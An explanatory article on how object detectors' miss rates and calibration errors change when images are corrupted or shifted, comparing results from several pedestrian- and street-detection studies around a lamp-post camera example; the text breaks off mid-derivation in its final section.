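# Calibration error and missed detections when images are corrupted

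## How detection accuracy, calibration and corruption are measured

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the box is right. A box with its label and score is called a detection. A detector's accuracy depends on how many of the real objects it finds and how many of its detections are wrong. Its calibration depends on how closely the scores match the share of detections that are right. For example, about 80% of detections with a score near 0.8 should be right.

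*Toward Robust Pedestrian Detection With Data Augmentation* (Cygert and Czyżewski, 2020), a study of pedestrian detectors, was partly funded by a project on cloud-based lighting for smart cities. Suppose a camera on a lamp post turns up the street lighting when someone walks by. At noon the camera detects nearly everyone. At dusk the image gets darker and grainier, and the camera detects fewer pedestrians. The operator can't tell from the output whether the street has emptied or the detector has begun to miss people, because a missed pedestrian produces no detection and so no score. The detection scores worked as probabilities at noon, but they may or may not still do so at dusk. Even if they do, the operator may not be able to learn anything from them about the people the detector missed.

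A deployed system discards detections that score below its operating threshold and acts on the rest. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold of an off-the-shelf detector, YOLOv8x, on clear-day images from the driving dataset BDD100K so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. At night, the same detector with the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Setting new thresholds for the night images brought the misses back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

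### Matching boxes to objects

Every measure below needs test images in which annotators have drawn a box around each real object. A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the annotator's, so evaluators need a rule for "close enough". The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(a,b)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(a\cap b)}{\mathrm{area}(a\cup b)}$$

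Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Suppose the annotator's box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box were another 5 pixels to the right, the IoU would drop to 2,500/5,500, or about 0.45. Pedestrian benchmarks conventionally require an IoU of 0.5, so only the first box would count as a hit. TU Delft, which hosts the benchmark page of the EuroCity Persons dataset, justifies this fairly lenient value on the grounds that pedestrians are not rigid.

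Matching on that benchmark is greedy, and each annotated object can match only one detection. If several detections overlap the same pedestrian well enough, the one with the highest score is matched. A matched detection is a true positive (TP), and an unmatched one is a false positive (FP), including lower-scoring duplicates. An annotated object that no detection matches is a false negative (FN), or miss. Evaluators also mark ignore regions, such as crowds too dense for individual boxes, where unmatched detections don't count as false positives.

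A classifier also has a fourth count, the true negatives. For a detector, a true negative would be a place in the image where it correctly reports nothing, and an image has no definite number of such places. A detector's accuracy therefore can't be calculated as a classifier's is, by dividing correct answers by all answers, and detection measures need a different denominator.

### Miss rate, precision and the summary scores

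The three basic quantities are

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{FPPI}=\frac{FP}{\text{number of images}}$$

where FPPI stands for false positives per image. Recall, the share of objects found, is 1 minus the miss rate. Suppose four images from the lamp-post camera show ten pedestrians in all, and the system keeps eight detections, six of which match someone. Then TP is 6, FP is 2 and FN is 4. The miss rate is 4/10, the precision is 6/8 and the FPPI is 0.5. The miss rate divides by the number of real objects, whereas precision divides by the number of kept detections.

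Cygert and Czyżewski print the miss rate with TP + FP in the denominator, which would give 4/8 instead of 4/10 in the example. Their version can also exceed 1. A detector with one correct detection, no false ones and nine misses would have a miss rate of 9. This is probably a misprint, since the rest of their definitions follow the standard benchmark. The formula above comes from TU Delft.

All three quantities depend on the operating threshold. As the threshold falls, the system keeps more detections, the miss rate can only go down or stay level, and false positives accumulate. Researchers who want to compare detectors without committing to one threshold therefore sweep through all of them and summarise the resulting curve. In pedestrian detection the standard summary is the log-average miss rate (LAMR):

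$$\mathrm{LAMR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f}\log \mathrm{mr}(c_f)\right)$$

Here $f$ takes nine values of FPPI, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 (one false positive per hundred images) to 1 (one per image). For each $f$, $c_f$ is the threshold that gives the highest FPPI not exceeding $f$, and $\mathrm{mr}(c_f)$ is the miss rate at that threshold. The exponential of an average of logarithms is a geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary average. For example, miss rates of 0.1 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.2 and an ordinary average of 0.25.

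A LAMR can be interpreted only if you know which pedestrians it was measured on. Most papers use the "reasonable" subset, which Cygert and Czyżewski describe as pedestrians taller than 50 pixels with less than 35% of the body hidden. In the first of the two leaderboards on the EuroCity Persons page, the benchmark team's Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector design, has a LAMR of 0.101 on the reasonable subset and 0.381 on occluded pedestrians.

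General object detection uses average precision (AP) instead. The evaluator sorts all detections by score, records precision and recall while working down the list, and averages the precision over all levels of recall. A higher AP is better, the reverse of LAMR. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match, while the version used with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The mean over object classes is often written mAP. Cygert and Czyżewski prefer LAMR for driving because a vehicle can usually tolerate only a limited number of false positives per image, and AP also includes precision beyond that limit.

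Neither LAMR nor AP gives the miss rate of a deployed system. LAMR's nine thresholds are reset for every test set, so a night-time LAMR describes what the detector would miss if someone had used labelled night images to retune it to each false-positive rate. The lamp-post camera has no labelled night images and keeps the threshold its installer chose. Taylor and colleagues make the same criticism of AP, which averages over thresholds and so doesn't show the miss rate at the one in use.

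### Calibration error, for classifiers and for detectors

The standard account of calibration comes from image classification, where the network gives one label and one confidence score per image. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{label is correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

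Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, one would then expect 80 to be correct. No finite test set can check this for every $p$, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same score. So the evaluator cuts the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, sorts the predictions into them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

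$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct, $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence, and $n$ is the total number of predictions across all bins. Perfect calibration gives an error of 0.

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated, even on clean images. Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on the same set of clean images. The large network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. A model is overconfident when its scores are higher than the observed share of correct answers, and underconfident when they are lower. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors that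 face images unlike their training data, reports that a detector can become overconfident or underconfident when conditions change, and that the direction can differ by class, object size or image region.

To carry ECE over to detectors, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, put precision where the classifier's accuracy stood. A detection is correct if its label is right and its IoU with a real object passes the chosen limit. A calibrated detector is then one for which 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 match an object. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is

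$$\mathrm{D\text{-}ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{prec}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

with $n$ now the number of detections.

Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears. They therefore binned detections by the box's horizontal and vertical position, width and height as well as by confidence. Five intervals for each of these five quantities make 3,125 bins, many of them nearly empty, and the evaluation skips any bin with fewer than eight detections. Many papers, including Cygert and Czyżewski's, bin over confidence alone and call the result ECE.

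A small calculation shows how the measure behaves. Suppose the lamp-post camera produces 100 detections over an evening, and the evaluator uses three bins.

| Confidence bin | Detections | Mean confidence | Correct | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 40 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The D-ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.10, so mean confidence and precision within a bin differ by ten percentage points on average. The detector is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and the formula uses absolute values so that these errors do not cancel. Comparing the overall mean confidence of 0.54 with the overall precision of 0.48 would give a gap of only 0.06. Because of the absolute values, a D-ECE of 0.10 does not show whether the scores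 are too high or too low. It also depends on the operating threshold and the choice of bins, and the calculation does not use the number of pedestrians actually in the street.

Calibration can get worse while the standard accuracy measures, LAMR and AP, stay the same, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score that a detector gives changes neither measure, since every detection keeps its rank. In this example, however, the D-ECE would rise from 0.10 to about 0.21. The most confident group would now have a score of 0.45 but still be right three times in four, and the middle group, now at 0.25, would join the lowest group in the first bin.

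### The common-corruptions test

To measure how image corruption affects detection accuracy and calibration, researchers mostly corrupt clean images on purpose. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) established the standard approach for image classification. It applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

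The corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and one moving quickly towards its subject. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, with a different fog pattern for each image. The digital group has changes in contrast, small elastic distortions, pixelation and JPEG compression. For the lamp-post camera at dusk, noise, brightness and contrast are the closest matches, though none of them reproduces dusk on its own.

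Hendrycks and Dietterich said that networks should not be trained on the test's corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data. This rule is easy to break by accident, since adding noise to training images is a popular technique. Cygert and Czyżewski trained some of their models with added noise, and printed those models' results on noise in grey because the test overlapped with the training.

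Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, the last a set of street scenes. They score a detector by its mean performance under corruption (mPC), the plain average of its AP over all corruptions and severities, and by the ratio of that figure to its AP on clean images (rPC):

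$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{AP}_{c,s}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A Faster R-CNN with an AP of 36.3 on clean COCO images averaged 18.2 on corrupted ones, an rPC of 50%. The same design had an rPC of 60% on PASCAL VOC but only 33% on Cityscapes, where many objects are small. Detectors have improved since, but corruption still lowers their accuracy. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that mAP falls steadily as severity rises for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), the mAP of YOLO-World, which finds objects from a text description, falls close to zero under severe pixelation and all three kinds of noise.

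At a given severity level, such as severity 3, different corruptions change an image by different amounts. Michaelis and colleagues measured how much each corruption changes the pixel values and found no simple relationship between that change and the loss of performance. Fog changes the whole image by a large amount but preserves local structure, and detectors still perform fairly well. Impulse noise changes few pixels but reduces performance drastically. An average over all 15 types therefore combines very different kinds of damage, and the mix is a convention that isn't based on how often each type occurs on a street.

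What makes the test so useful for comparing miss rate with calibration error is the pairing. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, point out that every corrupted image corresponds to exactly one clean image. The scene, the pedestrians and the annotators' boxes stay the same, so any change in a detector's results comes from the corruption. (Elastic distortion does shift object outlines a little, but hardly enough to matter at an IoU of 0.5.)

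### Synthetic corruption and real shifts

Images taken at real dusk cannot be paired this way, because different people are in the street, in different clothes, and the camera uses a longer exposure. If the night images come from another dataset, the city and the camera have changed too. Cygert and Czyżewski trained a Faster R-CNN on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrian images from German streets, and measured an LAMR of 17.86% on that dataset. On uncorrupted daytime images from EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 cities in 12 countries, the LAMR rose to 25.05%. They attribute the rise partly to harder scenes and partly to the shift between datasets, but the two figures alone are not enough to separate these causes.

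Splitting a single dataset by condition helps, though the labels can be imprecise. When Michaelis and colleagues trained on BDD100K images in clear weather and tested on rainy ones, AP fell only from 27.8 to 27.6, and they note that images labeled "rainy" often show only wet roads. Training on day images and testing on night images lowered AP from 30.0 to 21.5. Foggy Cityscapes is a compromise that renders realistic fog onto real street images, so each foggy image has a clear original. Its thickest fog cut AP from 36.4 to 18.7.

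Studies disagree on how well synthetic corruptions predict performance under real ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between performance under the common corruptions and performance on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Wang and colleagues cite work that found earlier synthetic datasets a poor guide to real shifts. The 2025 correlation is for the accuracy of segmentation models, which label every pixel, so it doesn't show whether calibration error carries over from synthetic to real corruptions. A strong correlation means that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the other, but the size of the fall in accuracy could still differ. It seems reasonable to use synthetic corruptions to study cause and effect, and to require real night or fog images before quoting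 a miss rate for a real street.

### Three questions about the two measures

Researchers now often report both accuracy and calibration. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, tested them on ACDC, and computed both mAP50 and ECE. Detection performance fell by as much as 62.9% at night, but the clear-weather baseline came from BDD100K, so that figure reflects the change of dataset as well as the dark. Reporting the two measures separately also doesn't show how they relate, which is what matters for the lamp-post camera.

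When an image degrades, miss rate and calibration error may rise together, or one may rise while the other stays level or falls. Even if both rise, they may not rise in proportion. If the miss rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, experiments are needed to show whether an ECE of 0.10 would rise to 0.20 or to 0.11. Comparing these changes requires care because miss rate is a share of objects, while ECE is an average gap between probabilities. If a camera's ECE is the same at dusk as at noon, its operator may have grounds only to trust the detections it reports, or also to believe that it misses few pedestrians. A pedestrian's safety might depend on whether that second belief is justified.

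## What happens to both measures when detectors are tested on degraded images

In 2020 Cygert and Czyżewski reported both LAMR and ECE for the same pedestrian detectors. They trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes and tested it on four sets of real photographs. CityPersons consists of Cityscapes images with boxes around the pedestrians, so it closely resembles the training data. EuroCity Persons supplied two sets from other cities, one of day images and one of night images. NightOwls contains 279,000 annotated night-time frames from three countries. Each LAMR is the mean over five training runs.

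Two further versions of the detector learned from stylised images as well. To stylise a photograph, a neural network repaints it in the texture of a painting, so that a pedestrian keeps the same outline but no longer looks like a photograph. The aim is to make the detector rely less on fine texture, because networks that depend on it tend to fail when the image changes. One version trained on equal numbers of original and fully stylised images. The other, Cygert and Czyżewski's own proposal, trained on photographs that had one stylised patch, 30% as wide and as high as the image. Cygert (2021), in *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning Algorithms for Visual Recognition*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the full set of figures, here with LAMR first and ECE second:

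| Training images | CityPersons | EuroCity, day | EuroCity, night | NightOwls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 17.86%, 0.1418 | 25.05%, 0.1468 | 45.50%, 0.1985 | 76.23%, 0.3765 |
| Half fully stylised | 17.83%, 0.1434 | 21.22%, 0.1660 | 30.69%, 0.1429 | 56.51%, 0.3393 |
| Stylised patches | 16.09%, 0.1429 | 21.04%, 0.1569 | 29.89%, 0.1572 | 56.10%, 0.3310 |

For the standard detector in the first row, LAMR was 82% higher and ECE 35% higher on the EuroCity Persons night images than on the day images. Switching from CityPersons to the EuroCity day images raised LAMR by 40% but hardly changed ECE.

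NightOwls is the exception. On that dataset, the standard detector's scores were off by almost 38 percentage points on average, which makes them nearly useless as probabilities, and its LAMR was above 76%. Cygert and Czyżewski attribute this to harder images and a larger shift from the training data. ECE can therefore rise steeply on degraded images, and an operator can't assume that night images from a particular street will resemble those in EuroCity Persons rather than those in NightOwls.

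On EuroCity Persons, the detector trained on stylised patches had almost the same ECE by day (0.1569) and at night (0.1572), but its LAMR rose by 42% at night. The half-stylised version was better calibrated at night, with ECE falling from 0.1660 to 0.1429, but its LAMR rose by 45%. If the operator of the lamp-post camera had checked only ECE, they would have concluded that nightfall had little effect on the first detector and improved the second.

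Cygert and Czyżewski point out that better accuracy can't explain the better calibration, since accuracy fell. Their ideal is an ECE that is small and stays the same on every dataset, which would mean that the model "knows what it does not know". The patch-trained detector's ECE was steady on EuroCity Persons but not small, and by day it was slightly higher than the standard detector's. ECE also doesn't account for the pedestrians the detector missed.

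### A more accurate detector with a larger calibration error

The same study tested a second design, CSP (Center and Scale Prediction), which predicts the centre and size of each pedestrian directly instead of adjusting a set of preset boxes. On clean CityPersons images, CSP had a better LAMR than Faster R-CNN (12.37% against 17.86%) but a worse ECE (0.2446 against 0.1418).

Neither CSP nor Faster R-CNN was consistently better at night. On EuroCity Persons, CSP's LAMR rose from 22.06% by day to 60.83% at night, well above Faster R-CNN's 45.5%. On NightOwls, CSP had the lower LAMR, at 65.48% against 76.23%. With stylised patches in its training images, CSP's night-time LAMR on EuroCity Persons was 31.17%, about half that of the standard version. Cygert and Czyżewski add that training on stylised images usually improved CSP's calibration too, especially at night.

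### Synthetic corruptions

Cygert and Czyżewski also applied the common corruptions to CityPersons images. The standard Faster R-CNN had a LAMR of 17.86% on clean images, 94.7% under noise, 69.6% under blur, 54.1% under weather corruptions and 51.8% under digital corruptions. Differences within a group were large. Fog and brightness changes each gave a LAMR of about 30%, but snow gave 89%. Elastic distortion gave 14.5%, lower than on clean images, which seems doubtful. In one of their examples, Gaussian noise at the second of the five severity levels is almost invisible to a person but still removes many detections.

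The study reports LAMR but not ECE for these corrupted images. Its calibration figures all come from the four real datasets, so they can't show how darkness or noise alone affects the scores. The conference chapter *Evaluating calibration and robustness of pedestrian detectors* (Cygert and Czyżewski, 2020) covers both corruption and calibration, but its abstract presents them as separate analyses and gives no figures.

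Cygert's dissertation does not give the missing ECE values for the pedestrian models, but it reports both measures for another Faster R-CNN, which detects all the object classes in Cityscapes. On clean images, that detector had an mAP of 0.386 and an ECE of 0.066. On corrupted versions of the images, its mAP fell by nearly three quarters, to 0.106. Its ECE, the average gap between its scores and its precision, rose by less than five percentage points, to 0.113, but this was a 71% increase.

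Cygert repeated the test with nine other set-ups, including ensembles, which run several detectors on the same image and merge their boxes. In all ten set-ups, mAP fell to 27–44% of its clean value and ECE rose by 48–82%. The result therefore holds for more than one trained network, although all ten set-ups used the same detector design and street scenes.

Accuracy and calibration did not always improve together. An ensemble of five standard detectors had a higher mAP than a single one, both on clean images (0.417) and on corrupted ones (0.122), but its ECE was also higher (0.078 and 0.129), which means worse calibration. MIMO (multi-input multi-output), which needs less computation than an ensemble, improved both measures. A MIMO detector trains on two images at once and produces a set of boxes for each. In use, it receives the same image twice and merges the two sets. On corrupted images,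 its mAP was 0.172 and its ECE 0.075, against 0.106 and 0.113 for the standard detector. Even one of the two outputs alone was more accurate than the standard detector on clean images, so Cygert suggests that the double task constrains training and makes the network learn more robust features.

The dissertation gives one ECE for all the corruptions together, so it doesn't show whether noise and fog affect the scores differently.

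### The same streets in fog

In *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (2022), Munir, Khan and colleagues measured both quantities on Cityscapes and on the thickest fog level of Foggy Cityscapes. They trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, on the clear images. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, while FCOS predicts boxes and classes in one stage. They report D-ECE in percentage points, so 15.1 means 0.151.

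Fog cut the AP50 of FCOS from 44.9 to 20.4 and raised its D-ECE from 15.1 to 18.4. It also cut the AP50 of Faster R-CNN, from 38.3 to 22.7, but lowered its D-ECE from 16.2 to 8.4. Faster R-CNN was therefore slightly worse calibrated than FCOS on clear images but much better calibrated in fog. Since both detectors were tested on the same streets in the same fog, whether calibration error rises or falls must depend on the detector as well as the weather.

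In fog, Faster R-CNN's confidence scores were better calibrated for the boxes it reported, but the detector was much worse at finding the objects in the street. A city that measured only D-ECE would therefore conclude that fog had improved the detector.

Munir and colleagues also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, which changes much more than the weather. Some detectors were trained on Sim10k, 10,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, or on KITTI, a set of road scenes with a different viewing angle, and tested on finding cars in Cityscapes. Others were trained on Cityscapes and tested on daytime images from BDD100K. With the two fog tests, this makes seven pairs of results. AP50 fell by 39% to 60% in every pair. D-ECE fell in four pairs, rose in two and changed by a tenth of a point in one. They report no error bars, so differences of a point or two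 may be due to chance, but a halving of D-ECE is unlikely to be.

Domain adaptation makes detectors more accurate in fog, so it can be used to test whether calibration improves with accuracy. Calibration got worse in two of the three adapted detectors described here. Adapted detectors learn from labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones. SWDA, which builds on Faster R-CNN, had an AP50 of 36.6 in fog, against 22.7 without adaptation, but its D-ECE was 11.2 against 8.4. In the version of SSAL that Munir and colleagues tested, which builds on FCOS, AP50 rose from 20.4 to 35.0 and D-ECE rose from 18.4 to 22.1. SSAL uses the detector's own detections on foggy images as labels. Munir and colleagues think this may make the detector overconfident, because the labels don't record how uncertain the original detections were. A third method, EPM, improved both measures, reaching an AP50 of 38.6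 and a D-ECE of 15.7.

Munir and colleagues' own remedy lowers the calibration error and does little for detection. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\mathrm{TCD}}=\tfrac12\,(d_{\mathrm{cls}}+d_{\mathrm{det}})$$

The first term, $d_{\mathrm{cls}}$, is the gap between the average score for a class and how often that class occurs in a small batch of training images. The second, $d_{\mathrm{det}}$, is the average gap between a predicted box's score and its IoU with the real object. With this penalty, FCOS's D-ECE in fog fell from 18.4 to 5.5, while its AP50 rose only from 20.4 to 22.4.

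Without the second term, the detector had a D-ECE of 8.1 and an AP50 of 23.8 in fog. The full penalty therefore gave better calibration but slightly worse detection than the first term alone. With the full penalty, the detector's AP50 in fog was less than half its clear-weather value of 48.3, but its D-ECE was lower than its clear-weather value of 9.4. A detector can evidently be well calibrated in fog even when it detects objects poorly there.

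### Pretrained detectors on other photographs

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of Kassel, found the reverse. The researchers took two detectors trained on COCO, adjusted their last layers to a smaller set of classes, and tested them on photographs from COCO and another collection, Open Images. The two collections differ in source, image quality and difficulty, but the researchers added no fog or noise. The detectors were Faster R-CNN and DETR. DETR uses a transformer, a network that relates all parts of the image to one another, to produce a fixed set of 100 predictions per image.

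On degraded images, both detectors' calibration error rose by a larger percentage than their mAP fell. On ten traffic classes, including people, cars and traffic lights, DETR's mAP fell 22%, from 0.488 to 0.381, while its calibration error rose 86%, from 0.036 to 0.067. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell 18%, and its calibration error more than doubled, from 0.057 to 0.135.

The choice of measure explains some of this. Huseljic and colleagues use top-label calibration error (TCE), which takes the root of the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so large gaps weigh more than they do in ECE. More importantly, they count missed objects. If no prediction matches a real car, they record an incorrect prediction of "background" with probability 1, so each missed object adds a confident error to the TCE.

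But missed objects don't seem to be the whole explanation. Huseljic and colleagues also report a calibration error based on precision, which is computed separately for each class and leaves out background predictions. It rose too, from 0.044 to 0.073 for DETR and from 0.061 to 0.108 for Faster R-CNN, so the scores of the reported boxes had also become less well calibrated.

The result also depended on which predictions were included. Faster R-CNN starts with 1,000 predictions per image, and its usual post-processing removes duplicates and predictions with low scores. On the shifted traffic images, TCE fell slightly for the raw predictions, from 0.065 to 0.056, but more than doubled for the filtered ones, which are the only predictions a user of the camera would see.

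Shifted images aren't necessarily degraded, as a simpler test with giraffes and elephants shows. The Open Images photographs had fewer animals per image, and the animals were about 50% larger. DETR's mAP rose from 0.701 to 0.718 and its TCE stayed at 0.019. Faster R-CNN's mAP rose slightly and its TCE fell slightly.

### The paired results together

The table below gives the results for detectors with standard training. The first four rows come from Cygert, the next seven from Munir and colleagues, and the last three from Huseljic and colleagues. Values are percentages, and changes are in percentage points. The number in brackets is the shifted value divided by the clean one, or by the value for the first dataset named. A higher LAMR is worse, and a higher AP is better.

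| Detector and change of images | Accuracy score | Change | Calibration error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, CityPersons to EuroCity day | LAMR 17.86 to 25.05 | +7.19 (1.40) | ECE 14.18 to 14.68 | +0.50 (1.04) |
| Faster R-CNN, EuroCity day to night | LAMR 25.05 to 45.50 | +20.45 (1.82) | ECE 14.68 to 19.85 | +5.17 (1.35) |
| Faster R-CNN, CityPersons to NightOwls | LAMR 17.86 to 76.23 | +58.37 (4.27) | ECE 14.18 to 37.65 | +23.47 (2.66) |
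| Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes to corrupted Cityscapes | mAP 38.6 to 10.6 | −28.0 (0.27) | ECE 6.6 to 11.3 | +4.7 (1.71) |
| FCOS, Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | AP50 44.9 to 20.4 | −24.5 (0.45) | D-ECE 15.1 to 18.4 | +3.3 (1.22) |
| Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | AP50 38.3 to 22.7 | −15.6 (0.59) | D-ECE 16.2 to 8.4 | −7.8 (0.52) |
| FCOS, Cityscapes to BDD100K | AP50 44.9 to 19.5 | −25.4 (0.43) | D-ECE 15.1 to 19.5 | +4.4 (1.29) |
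| Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes to BDD100K | AP50 38.3 to 23.3 | −15.0 (0.61) | D-ECE 16.2 to 16.3 | +0.1 (1.01) |
| FCOS, Sim10k to Cityscapes, cars | AP50 79.2 to 37.6 | −41.6 (0.47) | D-ECE 16.1 to 12.2 | −3.9 (0.76) |
| Faster R-CNN, Sim10k to Cityscapes, cars | AP50 66.2 to 33.9 | −32.3 (0.51) | D-ECE 23.7 to 13.9 | −9.8 (0.59) |
| FCOS, KITTI to Cityscapes, cars | AP50 94.1 to 37.4 | −56.7 (0.40) | D-ECE 15.1 to 13.0 | −2.1 (0.86) |
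| DETR, COCO to Open Images, traffic | mAP 48.8 to 38.1 | −10.7 (0.78) | TCE 3.6 to 6.7 | +3.1 (1.86) |
| Faster R-CNN, filtered, COCO to Open Images, traffic | mAP 47.3 to 38.7 | −8.6 (0.82) | TCE 5.7 to 13.5 | +7.8 (2.37) |
| Faster R-CNN, raw, COCO to Open Images, traffic | mAP 47.3 to 38.7 | −8.6 (0.82) | TCE 6.5 to 5.6 | −0.9 (0.86) |

Accuracy got worse in all fourteen rows, while calibration error rose in nine and fell in five. Calibration error also changed by fewer points than accuracy in every row, though only barely for the filtered Faster R-CNN on Open Images. This pattern is weaker than it looks, because most of the calibration errors start below 17 points and a point of AP is not equivalent to a point of D-ECE.

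The ratios are less consistent. The NightOwls results show that a severe enough change can raise both measures several times over. In the Kassel results for DETR and the filtered Faster R-CNN, calibration error changed by the larger proportion. In four of Munir and colleagues' seven pairs, calibration error went down, so calibration improved while accuracy fell. ECE can also stay flat, so knowing only that the images have got worse isn't enough to predict even whether it will rise or fall.

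Only the corrupted Cityscapes row and the two Foggy Cityscapes rows compare the same scenes with and without degradation. Their calibration errors changed by +4.7, +3.3 and −7.8 points, while AP fell by 41% to 73%. These rows are the best evidence in the table on the effect of corruption itself, but they all use the same German streets.

The figures also come from older designs. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, FCOS from 2019 and DETR from 2020. Newer detectors lose accuracy under corruption too, as the previous section reported, but the ratios in this table are not reliable estimates for a camera installed today.

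### Detection in three dimensions

Recent work has extended the same measurements to self-driving cars, where a detector must estimate each object's 3D position, size and heading. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) built a calibration test on nuScenes, a driving benchmark, for one detector that uses several cameras and one that uses LiDAR, a laser scanner. They note that recalibration usually fails after a shift because it applies the correction that suited clean data to every new input.

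The matching rule differs from the one for flat images. A detection is correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the real object's centre. D-ECE is calculated as before, with 25 bins, and averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A second measure, the location-aware calibration error (LaECE), gives partial credit for position. A matched detection whose centre is $d$ metres off counts as $1-d/2$, and a false detection counts as 0.

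Suppose every detection in a group has a score of 0.9 and matches a real object, but is half a metre off. Their precision is 1, so by D-ECE they are underconfident by 0.10. Their average location credit is 0.75, so by LaECE they are overconfident by 0.15. Whether the scores are too low or too high depends on whether the measure penalises location error in matched boxes.

To adjust scores in unfamiliar conditions, Beemelmanns and colleagues use the detector's internal description of each candidate object, a list of 256 numbers. They collect the descriptions that matched real objects in the training data and estimate how densely these fill the space of possible descriptions. A new candidate in a sparse region is unlike the objects the detector got right in training. As the researchers brightened the test images, the densities drifted steadily away from their usual values, so the method responds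 to this kind of degradation.

The density then changes the temperature, a number that controls how extreme the scores are. The detector first produces a raw value for each candidate, positive or negative, and divides it by the temperature before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature $T$ for everything. Here each candidate $z$ gets its own:

$$T(z)=T\,\bigl(1+\gamma\tanh(s_T\,z_{\mathrm{dens}})\bigr)$$

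The quantity $z_{\mathrm{dens}}$ is how far the candidate's density is from the average on the calibration data, in standard deviations. The learned factor $s_T$ controls how strongly the temperature changes with $z_{\mathrm{dens}}$, and $\gamma$ limits that change. With $\gamma=0.5$, the temperature stays between $0.5T$ and $1.5T$. Beemelmanns and colleagues report that their density-aware approach outperformed standard recalibration for both detectors, on both familiar and shifted data.

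Adjusting the temperature can improve the scores in heavy rain or glare without helping the detector find more objects. Suppose the detector divides each raw value by the temperature and then applies the usual sigmoid function. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the score for a raw value of 2 from 0.88 to 0.73, and the score for a raw value of −2 from 0.12 to 0.27. Both scores move towards 0.5, but no positive temperature can move either score past it. If the operating threshold is 0.5, the system therefore keeps the same detections and its miss rate does not change.

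## Why missed objects do not count in calibration error

Changing the temperature cannot recover a missed pedestrian, and calibration error has no term for that pedestrian either. To see why, write $G$ for the number of real objects and $n$ for the number of detections. For detection $i$, let $s_i$ be the confidence score, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the detection matches an object and 0 if it doesn't. Then

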